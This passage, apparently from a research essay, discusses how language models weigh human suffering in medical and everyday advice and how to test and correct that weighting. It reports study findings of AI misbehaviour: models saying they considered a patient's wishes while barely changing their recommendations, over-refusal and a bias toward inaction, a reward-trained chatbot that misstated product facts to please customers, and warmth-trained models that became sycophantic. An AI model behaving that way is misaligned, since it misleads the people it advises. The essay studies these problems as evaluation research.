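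Asking people once, afterwards, is much easier, but people don't remember suffering as the sum of its moments. In the classic experiment, described in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, volunteers held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most of them still found painful. Yet nearly 70 percent of the volunteers chose to repeat the longer trial, according to Mind Hacks' *Why you might prefer more pain* (2013), and participants also remembered it as less painful.

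The *peak-end rule* describes this pattern. People judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and hardly by its length. *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports a similar result for short films, some of them unpleasant. Each film had two versions, one three times as long as the other. A weighted average of a viewer's strongest and last ratings predicted the overall verdict well, and length added nothing to the prediction. A meta-analysis, *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), found the effect large and robust.

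*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested the rule on 682 patients having their bowel examined with a flexible tube. For half of them, chosen at random, the doctor let the tip of the tube rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out. These patients rated their pain in the last minutes at 1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5 in the other group. Afterwards they rated their total discomfort at 4.4, compared with 4.9.

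Across all the patients, remembered discomfort had almost no correlation with the length of the procedure (0.10). It correlated more strongly with the worst moment (0.44), the last three minutes (0.33) and the average of all the momentary ratings (0.56). The patients' memories therefore reflected how bad the pain had generally been, but not how long it lasted.

The argument for using memories is that people act on them. Over about the next five years, 45 percent of the patients who had ranked the colonoscopy as the worst of eight unpleasant experiences came back for another, compared with 64 percent of those who had ranked it as the least bad. The pain they had reported during the procedure did not significantly predict whether they returned. The gentler ending had little effect on return rates. Of the patients who had it, 53 percent returned, compared with 48 percent of the others, and the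 difference was significant only after the researchers adjusted for medical history and findings.

The peak-end rule may not apply to suffering that lasts for months, so a patient may not remember a six-month taper by its last week. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites research in which the influence of peak and end weakened between three and seven weeks after the event. It also cites a study in which people's judgment of a whole day mostly followed the average of their feelings, weighted by how long each had lasted, and the end of the day hardly mattered. In the trial reported in *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation*, 47 people finished an exercise test with two easier minutes. Their worst moment predicted how breathless they remembered being, and the end added nothing to the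 prediction.

Whether a model's advice looks right can depend on how suffering is measured. In a hypothetical example, Plan A causes ten days of discomfort rated 7, and Plan B causes the same ten days followed by ten more rated 3. Plan A totals 70 point-days and Plan B totals 100, so a model that recommends Plan A is right if suffering is measured by momentary reports. But if patients remember the average of the peak and the end, they will remember Plan A as a 7 and Plan B as a 5, and the same advice looks wrong.

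Reports people give during an experience are a better standard for a model's forecasts than their later memories, because adding suffering to an experience can make people remember it as better. Memories are still worth collecting because they help predict whether someone will attempt a second taper after a first one has failed.

### Whose weights to use

Health economists often use a *time trade-off* to measure how much pain is worth bearing for the sake of better health, which ratings of pain don't show. A person imagines living for ten years with some illness and says how many years in full health would be equally good. If the answer is eight, the illness has a value of 0.8, where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead. Hansen, Stavem and Rand (2021), in *Time trade-off with someone to live for*, note that some people bring other parts of their lives into the answer. A mother who won't give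 up any years with her children may therefore seem to regard severe pain as trivial.

Health services use such values to decide which treatments to pay for, and they disagree about whom to ask. *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) reports that the agency for England and Wales recommends the values of the general public, while the Swedish agency prefers those of people who have the condition. The paper collects the arguments from 82 articles. The arguments for asking patients are that they know what the illness is like, while healthy people work from an incomplete description and tend to overlook how patients adapt. The arguments for asking the public are that it pays for the treatments and that patients have an interest in the outcome. Adaptation can also count against patients' values, because a state may seem mild to people who have learned to expect less. The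 argument about who pays matters for a public budget but has little bearing on advice to one patient.

The answers depend on what people are valuing as well as on who they are. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* notes that the debate often confuses the two. A meta-analysis summarised in *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values for Dementia* found that patients and the public gave almost identical values to imagined states of health, although patients gave lower values when the time trade-off was used. When patients valued their own state and the public only imagined it, patients gave higher values. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspect that most of the reported differences come from how the values were measured.

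Suppose that, on a scale where 1 is full health, the public values life with some illness at 0.5, patients value it at 0.8, and a model's choices imply 0.65. The burden of the illness is the distance from full health, which is 0.5 for the public, 0.35 for the model and 0.2 for patients. The model therefore gives the burden 70 percent of the weight that the public does and 175 percent of the weight that patients do. A researcher could honestly report that the model underweights or overweights the burden, depending on which group it is compared with.

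Time trade-offs also work poorly for brief suffering. They usually concern years of life in a state that includes problems with walking or washing, whereas withdrawal may last a few weeks and consist almost entirely of feeling terrible.

For such cases, researchers can look at what people choose after going through the experience. Redelmeier and colleagues cite a finding that about 20 percent of women who refuse a mammogram give the pain of earlier ones as their only reason. They also cite a finding that about 40 percent of mentally competent survivors of cardiac arrest decided against being resuscitated again, at least partly because of what they remembered. These choices have real consequences, and they can reflect parts of the experience that no rating scale covers.

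They also reflect errors of memory, and they may depend on how the person feels when choosing, as the opioid users' choices did. A reference group made up only of people who have completed a taper would give withdrawal too little weight, because it would leave out those who couldn't bear it.

For advice about withdrawal or a painful treatment, the best default reference group is probably people who have been through it, including those who gave up. They should read the same patient description as the model and choose for that patient, when they are not in withdrawal or pain themselves. Researchers should name the group before they see any results, then report how the verdict would change if the public or doctors were the reference group instead.

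Testers also need to report how much the members of the comparison group disagree. Chandak and colleagues measured how much each physician's priorities differed from those of the other physicians, then checked whether a model differed more than physicians typically did. This avoids calling a model biased just because it differs from an average that few people share. But each physician had made only 50 choices, so some of the apparent disagreement was noise, which widens the range in which a model seems normal.

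### Two versions of every case

A model's claim that it considered a patient's wishes is poor evidence of how much they affected its recommendation. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, gave four models two medical cases and added a sentence in which the patient expressed a preference, such as caring more about quality of life than about its length. The models reported taking the preference into account every time, but their recommendations moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average on a five-point scale of treatment aggressiveness. The study had no reference group, so it can't show whether that was too little. The models also rated the aggressiveness themselves, and Basu ran each combination only once, so some of the movement may have been noise.

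A better test uses the model's choices and presents every case in two versions, called arms, with the same patient, decision and benefit. The *stated-suffering arm* also describes how bad the feeling will be, for example that patients like this one rate their discomfort at 8 out of 10 for ten days. The *event-only arm* leaves this out and mentions only that the patient will come off the drug. In the stated-suffering arm, the model has nothing to forecast, so any difference between its choices and the reference group's is a weighting error. In the event-only arm, it has to forecast the feeling itself. If its choices differ between the arms, its forecast is probably wrong.

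The closest published template concerns medical diagnosis, where the unknown is a probability rather than a feeling. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models how likely a patient was to have a disease and, separately, whether to diagnose it. In one condition, they supplied the true probability. They inferred from the decisions how heavily each model weighed a missed disease against a false alarm. All the tested models struggled to describe the weighting their own decisions implied, which is another reason to rely on choices.

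For suffering, the choice model could be

logit P(act) = a + b × benefit − c × felt cost

P(act) is the chance that the model recommends or takes the painful action, and its logit is the logarithm of P ÷ (1 − P). The weight on the benefit is b, the weight on the felt cost is c, and a is the general tendency to act. Researchers fit a, b and c to the choices in the stated-cost arm, once for the model and once for the reference group. They then compare the two values of c/b, the amount of benefit that makes up for one point-day of suffering.

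They have to use the ratio because c on its own also depends on how consistent the choices are. As Yamin and colleagues explain, if the costs and the random element in a decision both double, the choices stay the same. Both b and c will be small for a group of people who disagree with one another and large for a model that always follows the same rule.

A low ratio can also mean that the model overrates the benefit. Researchers can check this by repeating the test with a different benefit, such as money instead of health. If the model's ratio is below the reference group's for both benefits, the difference more likely comes from how the model weighs suffering.

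The model and the reference group must see the same range of offers. Yan and colleagues found that the value GPT-4o put on saving an hour of driving rose with the prices of the faster routes in the list. For a woman in her twenties with a degree who earned $25 an hour and was travelling on business, their fitted equations imply a value of about $8 for each hour saved with the cheapest set of routes and about $43 with the most expensive. People's valuations shift in the same direction. If patients saw small benefits and the model saw large ones, their valuations could differ only because of the offers they were shown.

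### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Patients and a model decide whether someone should accept a felt cost to gain extra days of good health. Their choices in the stated-cost arm give these weights, with a at zero for both:

| | b, per healthy day gained | c, per point-day | c/b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Model | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.35 |

The model's c is larger only because its choices are more consistent. Patients want half a healthy day in exchange for each point-day of suffering, while the model's choices imply 0.35 healthy days. The model's relative weight on suffering is therefore 0.35 ÷ 0.50, or 0.7.

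In the event-only arm, the model is then given two decisions. One patient is considering coming off a sedative, and another would have to give up a sport she loves to protect her heart. The model predicts a milder and shorter withdrawal than patients report. It predicts that losing the sport will hurt as much after a year as on the first day, while patients report that their distress falls evenly from 6 to 0.

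| | Withdrawal | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Felt cost that patients report | 8 points for 10 days = 80 | from 6 points to 0 over 360 days = 1,080 |
| Felt cost that the model predicts | 6 points for 7 days = 42 | 6 points for 360 days = 2,160 |
| Predicted ÷ reported | 0.525 | 2 |
| Relative weight | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Share of the suffering that the model counts | 37% | 140% |

The last row is the product of the two rows above it. Both errors reduce the share for withdrawal, but for the loss, the exaggerated forecast more than offsets the low weight.

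These shares change the advice. The reference group would accept the withdrawal only for a gain of at least 40 healthy days, but the model recommends it from about 15, so it would wrongly advise a patient who stands to gain 25 days to go through with it. In the stated-cost arm, where the case gives the full 80 point-days, the model recommends withdrawal only from 28 days and would advise this patient against it. The reference group would accept the loss for 540 days or more, but the model recommends accepting it only from 756, so it would advise some people against a sacrifice that they would have found worthwhile.

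Someone who tested the model only on withdrawal might conclude that it needs to give suffering about 2.7 times as much weight, which would raise the figure for withdrawal from 37 percent of the correct weight to 100. But the same multiplier would raise the figure for the loss from 140 percent of the correct weight to about 380.

The model's choices in the event-only arm also imply a forecast of how much suffering withdrawal causes. It accepts withdrawal in exchange for 14.7 or more healthy days. At 0.35 healthy days per point-day, that implies a forecast of 42 point-days (14.7 ÷ 0.35). If the model predicts 80 point-days when asked directly, it can predict roughly how bad withdrawal is but doesn't use that prediction when choosing. Giving it correct information about withdrawal would then do little to improve its advice.

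Putting a number into a case may itself draw attention to the suffering. A third version of each case can check for this by stating the model's own forecast, as Yamin and colleagues did with probabilities. In the example, that forecast is 6 out of 10 for seven days. If the model chooses as it did in the event-only arm, the gap between that arm and the stated-cost arm comes from its forecast. If it becomes more reluctant, it gives suffering more weight when someone mentions it, and the stated-cost arm makes it look more considerate than it is in ordinary use.

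The example also assumes that only the number of point-days matters and that the relative weight is the same for a short pain and a long sadness. Either assumption could be wrong. A larger study could vary intensity and length separately and fit a weight for each.

### A preference for doing nothing

A model that advises against a painful treatment may be trying to spare the patient pain, or just be biased toward inaction. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models endorsed inaction in moral dilemmas more often than people did, a tendency called *omission bias*. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the models also chose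 it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it didn't.

The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. The resulting gap was 9.8 to 33.7 percentage points for the models and 4.6 for people. Both biases probably come from post-training. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed them strongly, while the base model did not.

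The constant a in the formula absorbs some of this reluctance, but not all of it if a model becomes more passive as the stakes rise. A safer method is to change what happens if nobody does anything, and separately to change which answer means "yes". Four versions of a case about a painful biopsy would tell the explanations apart:

| Situation and question | Avoids pain | Prefers inaction | Always says no |
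|---|---|---|---|
| Not booked: should she book it? | No | No | No |
| Not booked: should she leave it unbooked? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Booked: should she cancel it? | Yes | No | No |
| Booked: should she keep the appointment? | No | Yes | No |

If every case in a test is a decision about whether to book a biopsy, a passive model would look compassionate merely because doing nothing avoids the pain of the procedure. The same model could look callous in cases where doing nothing causes the suffering, such as an untreated toothache.

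*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of this kind in 218 dilemmas. In one, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend can end its suffering by killing it. In one version the friend will do so only if the driver says to, and in the other the friend will do so unless the driver objects. A model that chooses inaction in both versions lets the deer suffer in the first and die in the second, so it has no settled view about which is better for the deer. Eight models chose inaction in both versions in 6 to 55 percent of the dilemmas. Among newer models, the figure was 18 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12 percent for Grok 4.3.

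In these pairs, inaction always meant answering "no", so the figures may partly reflect the models' tendency to say no. Lee's group also kept only dilemmas on which a model gave conflicting answers when it played five kinds of moral philosopher. On a random sample of the original dilemmas, the eight models averaged about 17 percent rather than 30.

Trying to remove this bias with a prompt can create the opposite one. When the models reasoned step by step, their average rate of inaction in both versions fell from 30 to 14 percent, but their rate of action in both rose from 6 to 14 percent. Asking them to imagine the reversed situation raised inaction in both versions to 57 percent. A test of how models weigh suffering should therefore measure the preference for inaction rather than try to remove it with a prompt.

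### Noise, wording and refusals

Because a model's answers can vary from run to run, as in the pain audit, each version of a case needs many runs. If a model accepts an offer half the time, its measured acceptance rate has a standard error of about 16 percentage points with ten runs and 5 points with 100. More runs can't make up for too few cases, because they only measure the model's answers about the same patients more precisely. If a model's answers never vary, the formula doesn't work, because the best-fitting b and c become infinitely large. Researchers then have to offer many closely spaced benefits and find the point at which the answer changes.

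Some models have no exchange rate to measure. Reusens and colleagues also gave their hotel-room choices to four smaller models, which often picked the first room whatever it offered, or chose as if a higher price were an advantage. In a test of suffering, the equivalent would be a model whose choices imply a preference for more pain or less health. Testers should report that such a model's choices make no sense, because a ratio calculated from them would look precise but be meaningless.

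Researchers should present cases both one at a time and side by side, as Marks and Vollberg did with sums of money. They should ask for the forecast and the decision in separate conversations, because a model that has just predicted terrible nausea may give it more weight than it would for an ordinary user.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that just changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral judgements. They concluded that earlier findings about those judgements do not hold. A test of how a model weighs suffering therefore needs several wordings and both orders of the options. It should also describe the benefit and the suffering at similar length, as the hotel experiment suggests.

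Test results should report refusals separately. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked o1-mini 1,000 times whether to push a man off a footbridge to save several others. It answered yes 40 percent of the time and no 19 percent, gave an evasive answer 7 percent of the time and refused 33 percent. Yes therefore made up 40 percent of all responses but 67 percent of the clear answers. The model almost never refused to answer a much milder version of the dilemma.

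If models refuse more often when the pain is severe, leaving refusals out removes the cases where the pain had the most effect, and c comes out too low. Counting every refusal as a decision to spare the patient could make c too high. Reporting both results gives a range. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* used a standard follow-up message asking the model to pick one of the options. This produces an answer, though perhaps not the one a user would get.

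### Agents that have to find out

An agent may never learn how much suffering its actions cause unless it checks. Foom Magazine's *Leading models take chilling tradeoffs* describes a study that gave models 2,440 workplace scenarios. In one, new harvesting rules would raise crop yields by 10 percent, but would also raise minor injuries to the workers, such as sprains and cuts, by 10 percent. This resembles a test arm in which the harm is stated, because the prompt mentions the injuries. But the prompt doesn't include the current number of injuries, so neither a model nor a reader can work out how much suffering the decision would add.

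A test for agents would vary where the agent can find information about the patient's suffering. For example, an agent might have to schedule a patient's dose reductions, with access to a calendar, a price list and a folder of documents. In one version, the agent reads in its instructions how bad the last reduction was. In another, that information is in a symptom diary that the agent can open. In a third, the agent can learn it only by asking the patient. The researchers would record whether the agent seeks out this information and what schedule it chooses.

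Suppose the agent in the worked example opens the diary in 40 of 100 runs. In those runs, the diary gives it the true amount of suffering, and it gives that suffering 70 percent of the proper weight. In the other 60, it relies on its own forecast and gives the suffering 37 percent of the proper weight. The average is 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 37, or about 50 percent. Opening the diary every time would raise this to 70 percent, without any change in how much weight the agent gives to what it reads.

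An agent may rarely open a diary describing someone's pain because it is careless about suffering, or because it rarely opens any file. To tell the difference, researchers can hide a fee in a similar document the same number of clicks away. An agent that regularly finds the fee but not the diary pays more attention to money than to pain. Researchers should also vary which dates are preselected and which file appears first, because Cherep (2026) found in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* that such features can influence what an agent chooses for a user.

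A model's questions about suffering can burden the person it asks. A patient in withdrawal, for example, may not want to answer ten questions about how they feel, so the test should count the questions and check whether the answer to each could have changed the model's decision.

Agents can also keep working after the first decision, so the simulated patient could send a discomfort rating every few days. In half of the runs, the rating would rise from 4 to 8 in the third week. The researchers could then compare how often agents slow the taper in runs with and without the rise. An agent that keeps the same pace in both groups is not using the ratings.

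## What could correct the bias

Most proposed remedies address only one kind of error, because better information can correct a forecast error but a weighting error needs a different way of deciding. Giving all suffering more weight would not work, because a model may underrate the suffering caused by withdrawal and overrate the suffering caused by a loss.

### Asking the person

Telling a model to put itself in the patient's place is an easy way to try to improve its forecast, but the same advice doesn't seem to work for people. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments in which people judged what others thought or felt, for example by reading faces, spotting fake smiles or guessing a partner's preferences. Imagining the other person's perspective didn't consistently make them more accurate, and if anything made them slightly less accurate, although about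 two thirds of the 336 people surveyed expected it to help.

The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner directly. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. Others spent that time asking their partner about half or all of the statements.

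| Preparation | Average error, in points | Exactly right, out of 20 | Believed they had exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any strategy they liked | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asking about half the statements | 1.15 to 1.21 | 6.4 to 7.4 | 13.5 to 14.5 |
| Asking about all of them | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

The partners answered in ordinary words, so the people who asked still had to work out the ratings themselves. Imagining gave people no new information. The same instruction to imagine might help a language model a little, by drawing out knowledge from its training that it would not otherwise use, but it can't supply facts about the particular patient. A longer description of the patient may not help much either. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) found that richer profiles did not let models predict individuals' answers faithfully.

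Asking is less reliable here than it was with the couples, who already had opinions about the statements. A patient who has never been through withdrawal can't say how it will feel, and will probably underrate it if they feel fine when asked. But they can say how the last dose cut felt, how they are sleeping and what they fear most, so a model should ask about those things, and ask again once the taper has begun.

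Repeated ratings of how people feel may be more useful for correcting the bias than long messages. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,764 short texts by 137 people, mostly American service workers, who also rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt. GPT-5's estimates of their current feeling correlated with their own ratings at 0.67. To predict the next change in feeling, a simple formula that used only the last rating reached a correlation of 0.62, and adding information from the text lowered it to 0.43. The best method reached 0.68 and also ignored the text, using only recent ratings and a few numbers fitted to each person.

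The formula succeeds partly because someone already at the top of the scale can only stay there or go down. The result still suggests a sensible division of labour for a taper, in which the patient sends a number every few days, a simple formula predicts the next one, and the language model reads the patient's messages for things the number leaves out, such as a missed prescription.

### Using the reports of people who have been through it

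The best way to predict how an experience will feel may be to ask somebody who has already had it. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009), 25 women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photo and profile, while others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, predictions based on the other woman's rating had half the error of those based on the photo and profile.

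In a second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel if other people judged them to have an unflattering personality type. Knowing how one other student had reacted reduced the error in their predictions by 63 percent compared with reading a description of the personality types. In both experiments, most people thought the description would be more useful.

A speed date and an unkind verdict are minor events, and reactions to them may vary less than reactions to withdrawal. Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*, tested the idea on illness. They asked 591 people, nearly all students, to imagine how happy they would be after a year with a kidney disease. Some read a description of life on dialysis, some read only that ten patients had reported an average happiness of 6.5 out of 9, and some read both. People who saw only the patients' average made the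 predictions closest to it, followed by those who saw both. But even those who saw only the average expected to be less happy than the patients were.

Nobody in the study became ill, so the comparison assumes that these students would have felt much as the patients did. In further experiments, an invented average of 2.5 lowered people's predictions, so giving people an average can mislead them if the figure is false. People also gave an average from 1,000 patients no more weight than one from ten.

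A model could use the same method more consistently. It would base its forecast on how people who took a similar dose and tapered at a similar pace rated their withdrawal, rather than on everything it has read about withdrawal. It would adjust that forecast only for a stated reason, such as the patient's experience of an earlier taper. It should also report the spread of the ratings, because an average would hide how bad withdrawal is for the patients who suffer most.

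Some evidence suggests that showing a model real cases helps it identify people with severe mental health problems. *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning* (2026) tested whether models could forecast people's mental health from smartphone data. Without examples, Qwen3-4B classified everyone as "normal", which was right 55 percent of the time but missed every mild, moderate and severe case. With examples of similar cases, its accuracy rose only to 57 percent, but it identified 23 percent of the severe cases, which is still far too few to rely on.

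How well the method works depends on whose reports the model looks up. Suppose 1,000 people taper off a drug and 100 of them have severe withdrawal. If 30 percent of those 100 write about it online, but only 3 percent of the other 900 do, there will be 30 severe accounts and 27 milder ones. More than half of the accounts would then describe severe withdrawal, even though only a tenth of the patients had it.

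If researchers know how likely each group is to write, they can correct the proportions by counting each severe account about 3.3 times and each milder one about 33 times, but they rarely know this. A better source is a study that enrols people before they start and keeps asking them for ratings, including after they quit. These studies are slow and expensive, but one good set of ratings could be used for many models.

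### Whether the answer changes the advice

Better information doesn't help if the model mentions it and then recommends what it would have recommended anyway. The models in Basu's experiment came close to doing this. Basu measured how far their recommendations shifted and divided each shift by 4, the distance between the most conservative score (1) and the most aggressive (5). On this index, the average shift ranged from 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.27 for DeepSeek-R1, or 13 to 27 percent of the scale. The paper also describes the shifts as 3 to 7 percent of the maximum, which doesn't match the index.

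Two of the twelve statements come closest to being about the suffering that treatment causes. In one, the patient puts quality of life first and wants fewer burdensome side effects. In the other, the patient wants to live as long as possible, even with severe side effects. The table shows the average size of the shift for each, in points.

| Model | Score with no stated wishes | Patient wants fewer side effects | Patient wants a longer life |
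|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

Claude and Gemini both started at 2, so they could move only one point down, toward comfort, but three points up, toward longer life. This may partly explain why they seem to respond to a wish for longer life and mostly ignore a wish for comfort. Their recommendations may already have been about as gentle as the case allowed. Dividing every shift by 4 makes such models look less responsive than they are.

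The study is also very small. It had 104 trials, one for each combination of four models, two cases and 13 conditions, and four trials produced unreadable answers. Changing one answer could noticeably alter a model's result.

Basu then tried six changes to the prompt, using only GPT-5.2 and one case, a patient with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. The table shows how far the recommendations moved on average, how many of eight statements moved them in the expected direction, and how many of the 13 scores differed from the original run.

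| Change to the prompt | Average shift, in points | Expected direction, out of 8 | Scores that changed, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 4 | – |
| List the patient's values first | 0.58 | 4 | 2 |
| Score each option against those values | 0.92 | 5 | 5 |
| Explain what opposite values would change | 0.92 | 4 | 2 |
| Give examples of how values should matter | 0.92 | 4 | 5 |
| Have a second prompt review the advice | 0.67 | 4 | 2 |
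| State the model's own leanings first | 0.92 | 5 | 5 |

None of the changes had a statistically significant effect. The two that look best each gained one statement out of eight. The examples also told the model how some of the values should change the advice, so a gain from them might have shown only that the model could follow an instruction.

Basu recorded the reviewer's comments but never used them to revise the advice, so the review was not a fair test. It does show that scores can change by chance, because its first prompt was identical to the original run's and two of the 13 scores still changed. The prompts that asked for a list of values or for the effect of opposite values also changed only two scores each, so chance could account for much of their effect.

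These results don't show whether a good prompt could solve the problem, but they are a reason not to rely on the most natural one, which asks the model to list what matters to the patient before it answers. Asking the model to score the options is more promising in principle because it connects the patient's wishes to the choice, but the model can decide first and then fill in scores that justify that decision. A developer can test for this by changing only the stated level of pain and checking whether both the scores and the recommendation change.

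### Training on what people report

Developers can also train a model to predict the ratings people give. The simplest reward, a point for each correct answer, makes compression worse. Suppose that 60 percent of patients call their withdrawal mild, 30 percent moderate and 10 percent severe, and that the model can't tell them apart. It is right 60 percent of the time if it always says "mild", but only 46 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) if it gives the three answers in their true proportions, so it learns never to predict severe withdrawal.

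Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, add a second reward to counter this. In its simplest form, it is

reward for an answer = share of people who give it − share of the model's recent answers that give it

If 10 percent of a group report severe withdrawal and the model predicts it 2 percent of the time, each "severe" prediction adds 0.08 to the reward. If the model predicts "mild" 90 percent of the time, each "mild" prediction subtracts 0.30. The researchers calculate the shares separately for groups such as age bands or income levels, and they keep the reward for correct answers so that training still pushes the model to match individuals.

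In tests on American opinion surveys with a small model, Qwen3-4B, the method reduced the gap between the model's spread of answers and people's by 34.5 percent compared with rewarding correct answers alone, and by 14.6 percent on new questions. Accuracy hardly changed. Earlier work summarised in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) found that training on survey data worked better than prompting, reducing a similar gap by 38 to 54 percent.

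A model can match the overall spread of people's answers without capturing how groups differ. Ma and colleagues included a method that ignored who the respondents were and gave every group the same mix of answers, and it matched the spread almost perfectly. A model like that would predict the right number of severe withdrawal cases but assign them to patients at random.

All of this work concerns opinions, and no comparable dataset exists for withdrawal. Ma and colleagues trained on about 169,000 answers to 174 questions, but ratings of withdrawal would have to come from people while they are suffering, often over several weeks.

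Training can also change how a model gives advice, by rewarding it for the results of its advice instead of how much people like the answer. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed why this matters with a chatbot that helped simulated customers choose products. When the reward depended on the customer's satisfaction right after the conversation, ratings rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to exaggerate, and in one example it told a customer who needed an 8K television that two models had this resolution, when neither did.

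Liang and colleagues then let the evaluator see a simulated outcome before giving feedback, such as whether the television met the customer's needs. Training on this feedback raised both satisfaction and real value. The approach also did better in an online study with human participants. Similarly, a chatbot may please a patient by saying they will hardly notice a taper, but the patient would rate that answer lower if asked six weeks later.

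Simulated outcomes are a weaker check on advice about suffering than on advice about televisions. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation don't reward a model for misleading people, because the model's advice doesn't affect those errors. But if the simulation makes withdrawal too mild, training will still reward advice to taper too fast. Training a model to weigh suffering therefore requires reports from real people, or at least a simulation that researchers have checked against such reports.

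The reward must also include the benefit of the treatment, because a model rewarded only for low suffering would learn to advise against anything that hurts. People remember endings so well that, if the reward comes from a single rating at the end, the model could learn to add a gentle last week instead of making the worst weeks easier. Ratings collected throughout the taper would prevent that.

### Training a model to sound kinder

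Training a model to sound more caring, as a developer might do after finding that it neglects suffering, can make its advice worse. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote models' replies to sound warmer while trying to keep the content the same, then trained five models on them. On questions with checkable answers, the warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' on average, and 8.6 points higher on medical questions.

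The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. It was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, because the warm models agreed with the user more often. People who ask about a loss or a painful treatment are often sad or mistaken. A warm model might agree with a widow who says she will never feel better, or with a patient who is confident that stopping a sedative overnight is safe.

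The warm models' extra errors probably did not come from further training in itself. In the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the researchers trained three of the models on cold, direct replies instead, and the models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than before to 13 points lower. Just telling two of the models to be warm had a similar effect to training them to be warm, but it was smaller and less consistent. The warm models did about as well as the originals on most tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem.

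The questions were factual and none asked how someone would feel, so the effect on estimates of suffering is unknown. The experiment does show that developers should retest a model's forecasts and recommendations after changing its tone, though it doesn't show that every warm model must be less accurate.

### Rules for the decision

Developers can correct some errors in weighing without new training by requiring the model to take certain steps before it recommends or does something painful. The rules below follow from the evidence on people and models, but nobody appears to have tested them together.

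The model should state separately how bad the feeling is likely to be, how long it is likely to last and what could relieve it. "Withdrawal can be uncomfortable" could describe either three restless nights or two months of panic. Separate statements are easier to check against patients' ratings, and they make it harder to overlook duration, as people tend to do. They also make the answer longer. A precise number may sound more certain than it is, so the model should give a range and cite its source.

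Before advising for or against a treatment, the model should look for a version that hurts less. The table compares the invented taper from the discussion of testing with two other versions, for a patient who would gain 25 healthy days. As before, patients want half a healthy day in return for each point-day.

| Plan | Felt cost | Healthy days needed | Worth it for 25 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 8 points for 10 days = 80 | 40 | No |
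| With treatment that halves the discomfort | 4 points for 10 days = 40 | 20 | Yes |
| At a slower pace | 3 points for 30 days = 90 | 45 | No |

Relief makes the taper worthwhile, even though the goal and the weight on suffering are unchanged. The slower pace is worst by this count because it replaces a short, severe withdrawal with a long, mild one. But the count assumes that the patient can get through ten days at an intensity of 8. If they would give up on the fourth day, only the other two plans are feasible. A model that reports only the total would miss this, which is another reason to keep intensity and duration separate.

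When reasonable people would disagree, the model should explain the choice and leave it to the person. Suppose most patients want between 0.3 and 0.8 healthy days in return for each point-day. They would then need to gain between 24 and 64 healthy days from the original plan. A model could recommend the taper for a gain of 100 days and advise against it for a gain of 10. At 25 or 50 days, the answer depends on the patient's priorities, which aren't available to the model.

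Handing the choice back can be a way to avoid a difficult answer. A patient who asks what to do usually wants more than a list of considerations, and may be choosing while they feel fine. It helps to decide in advance what will happen if things get worse, for instance that a taper will pause if discomfort stays above 7 for three days. When the patient is struggling, they can then use a rule they made while calm. They should also be free to change it, because the severe days may teach them something they could not have known earlier.

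An agent that asked about every late dinner would be useless. It could instead ask once how long the user will wait for food and what refund would make up for the wait, then check again only when an offer falls near that limit. But it should always ask before accepting pain on someone's behalf, because models weigh the same pain so differently.

### Whether warnings do harm

This much attention to suffering could frighten people away from helpful treatments. Walsh and Ayton used an invented average to show that a pessimistic number easily changes what people expect.

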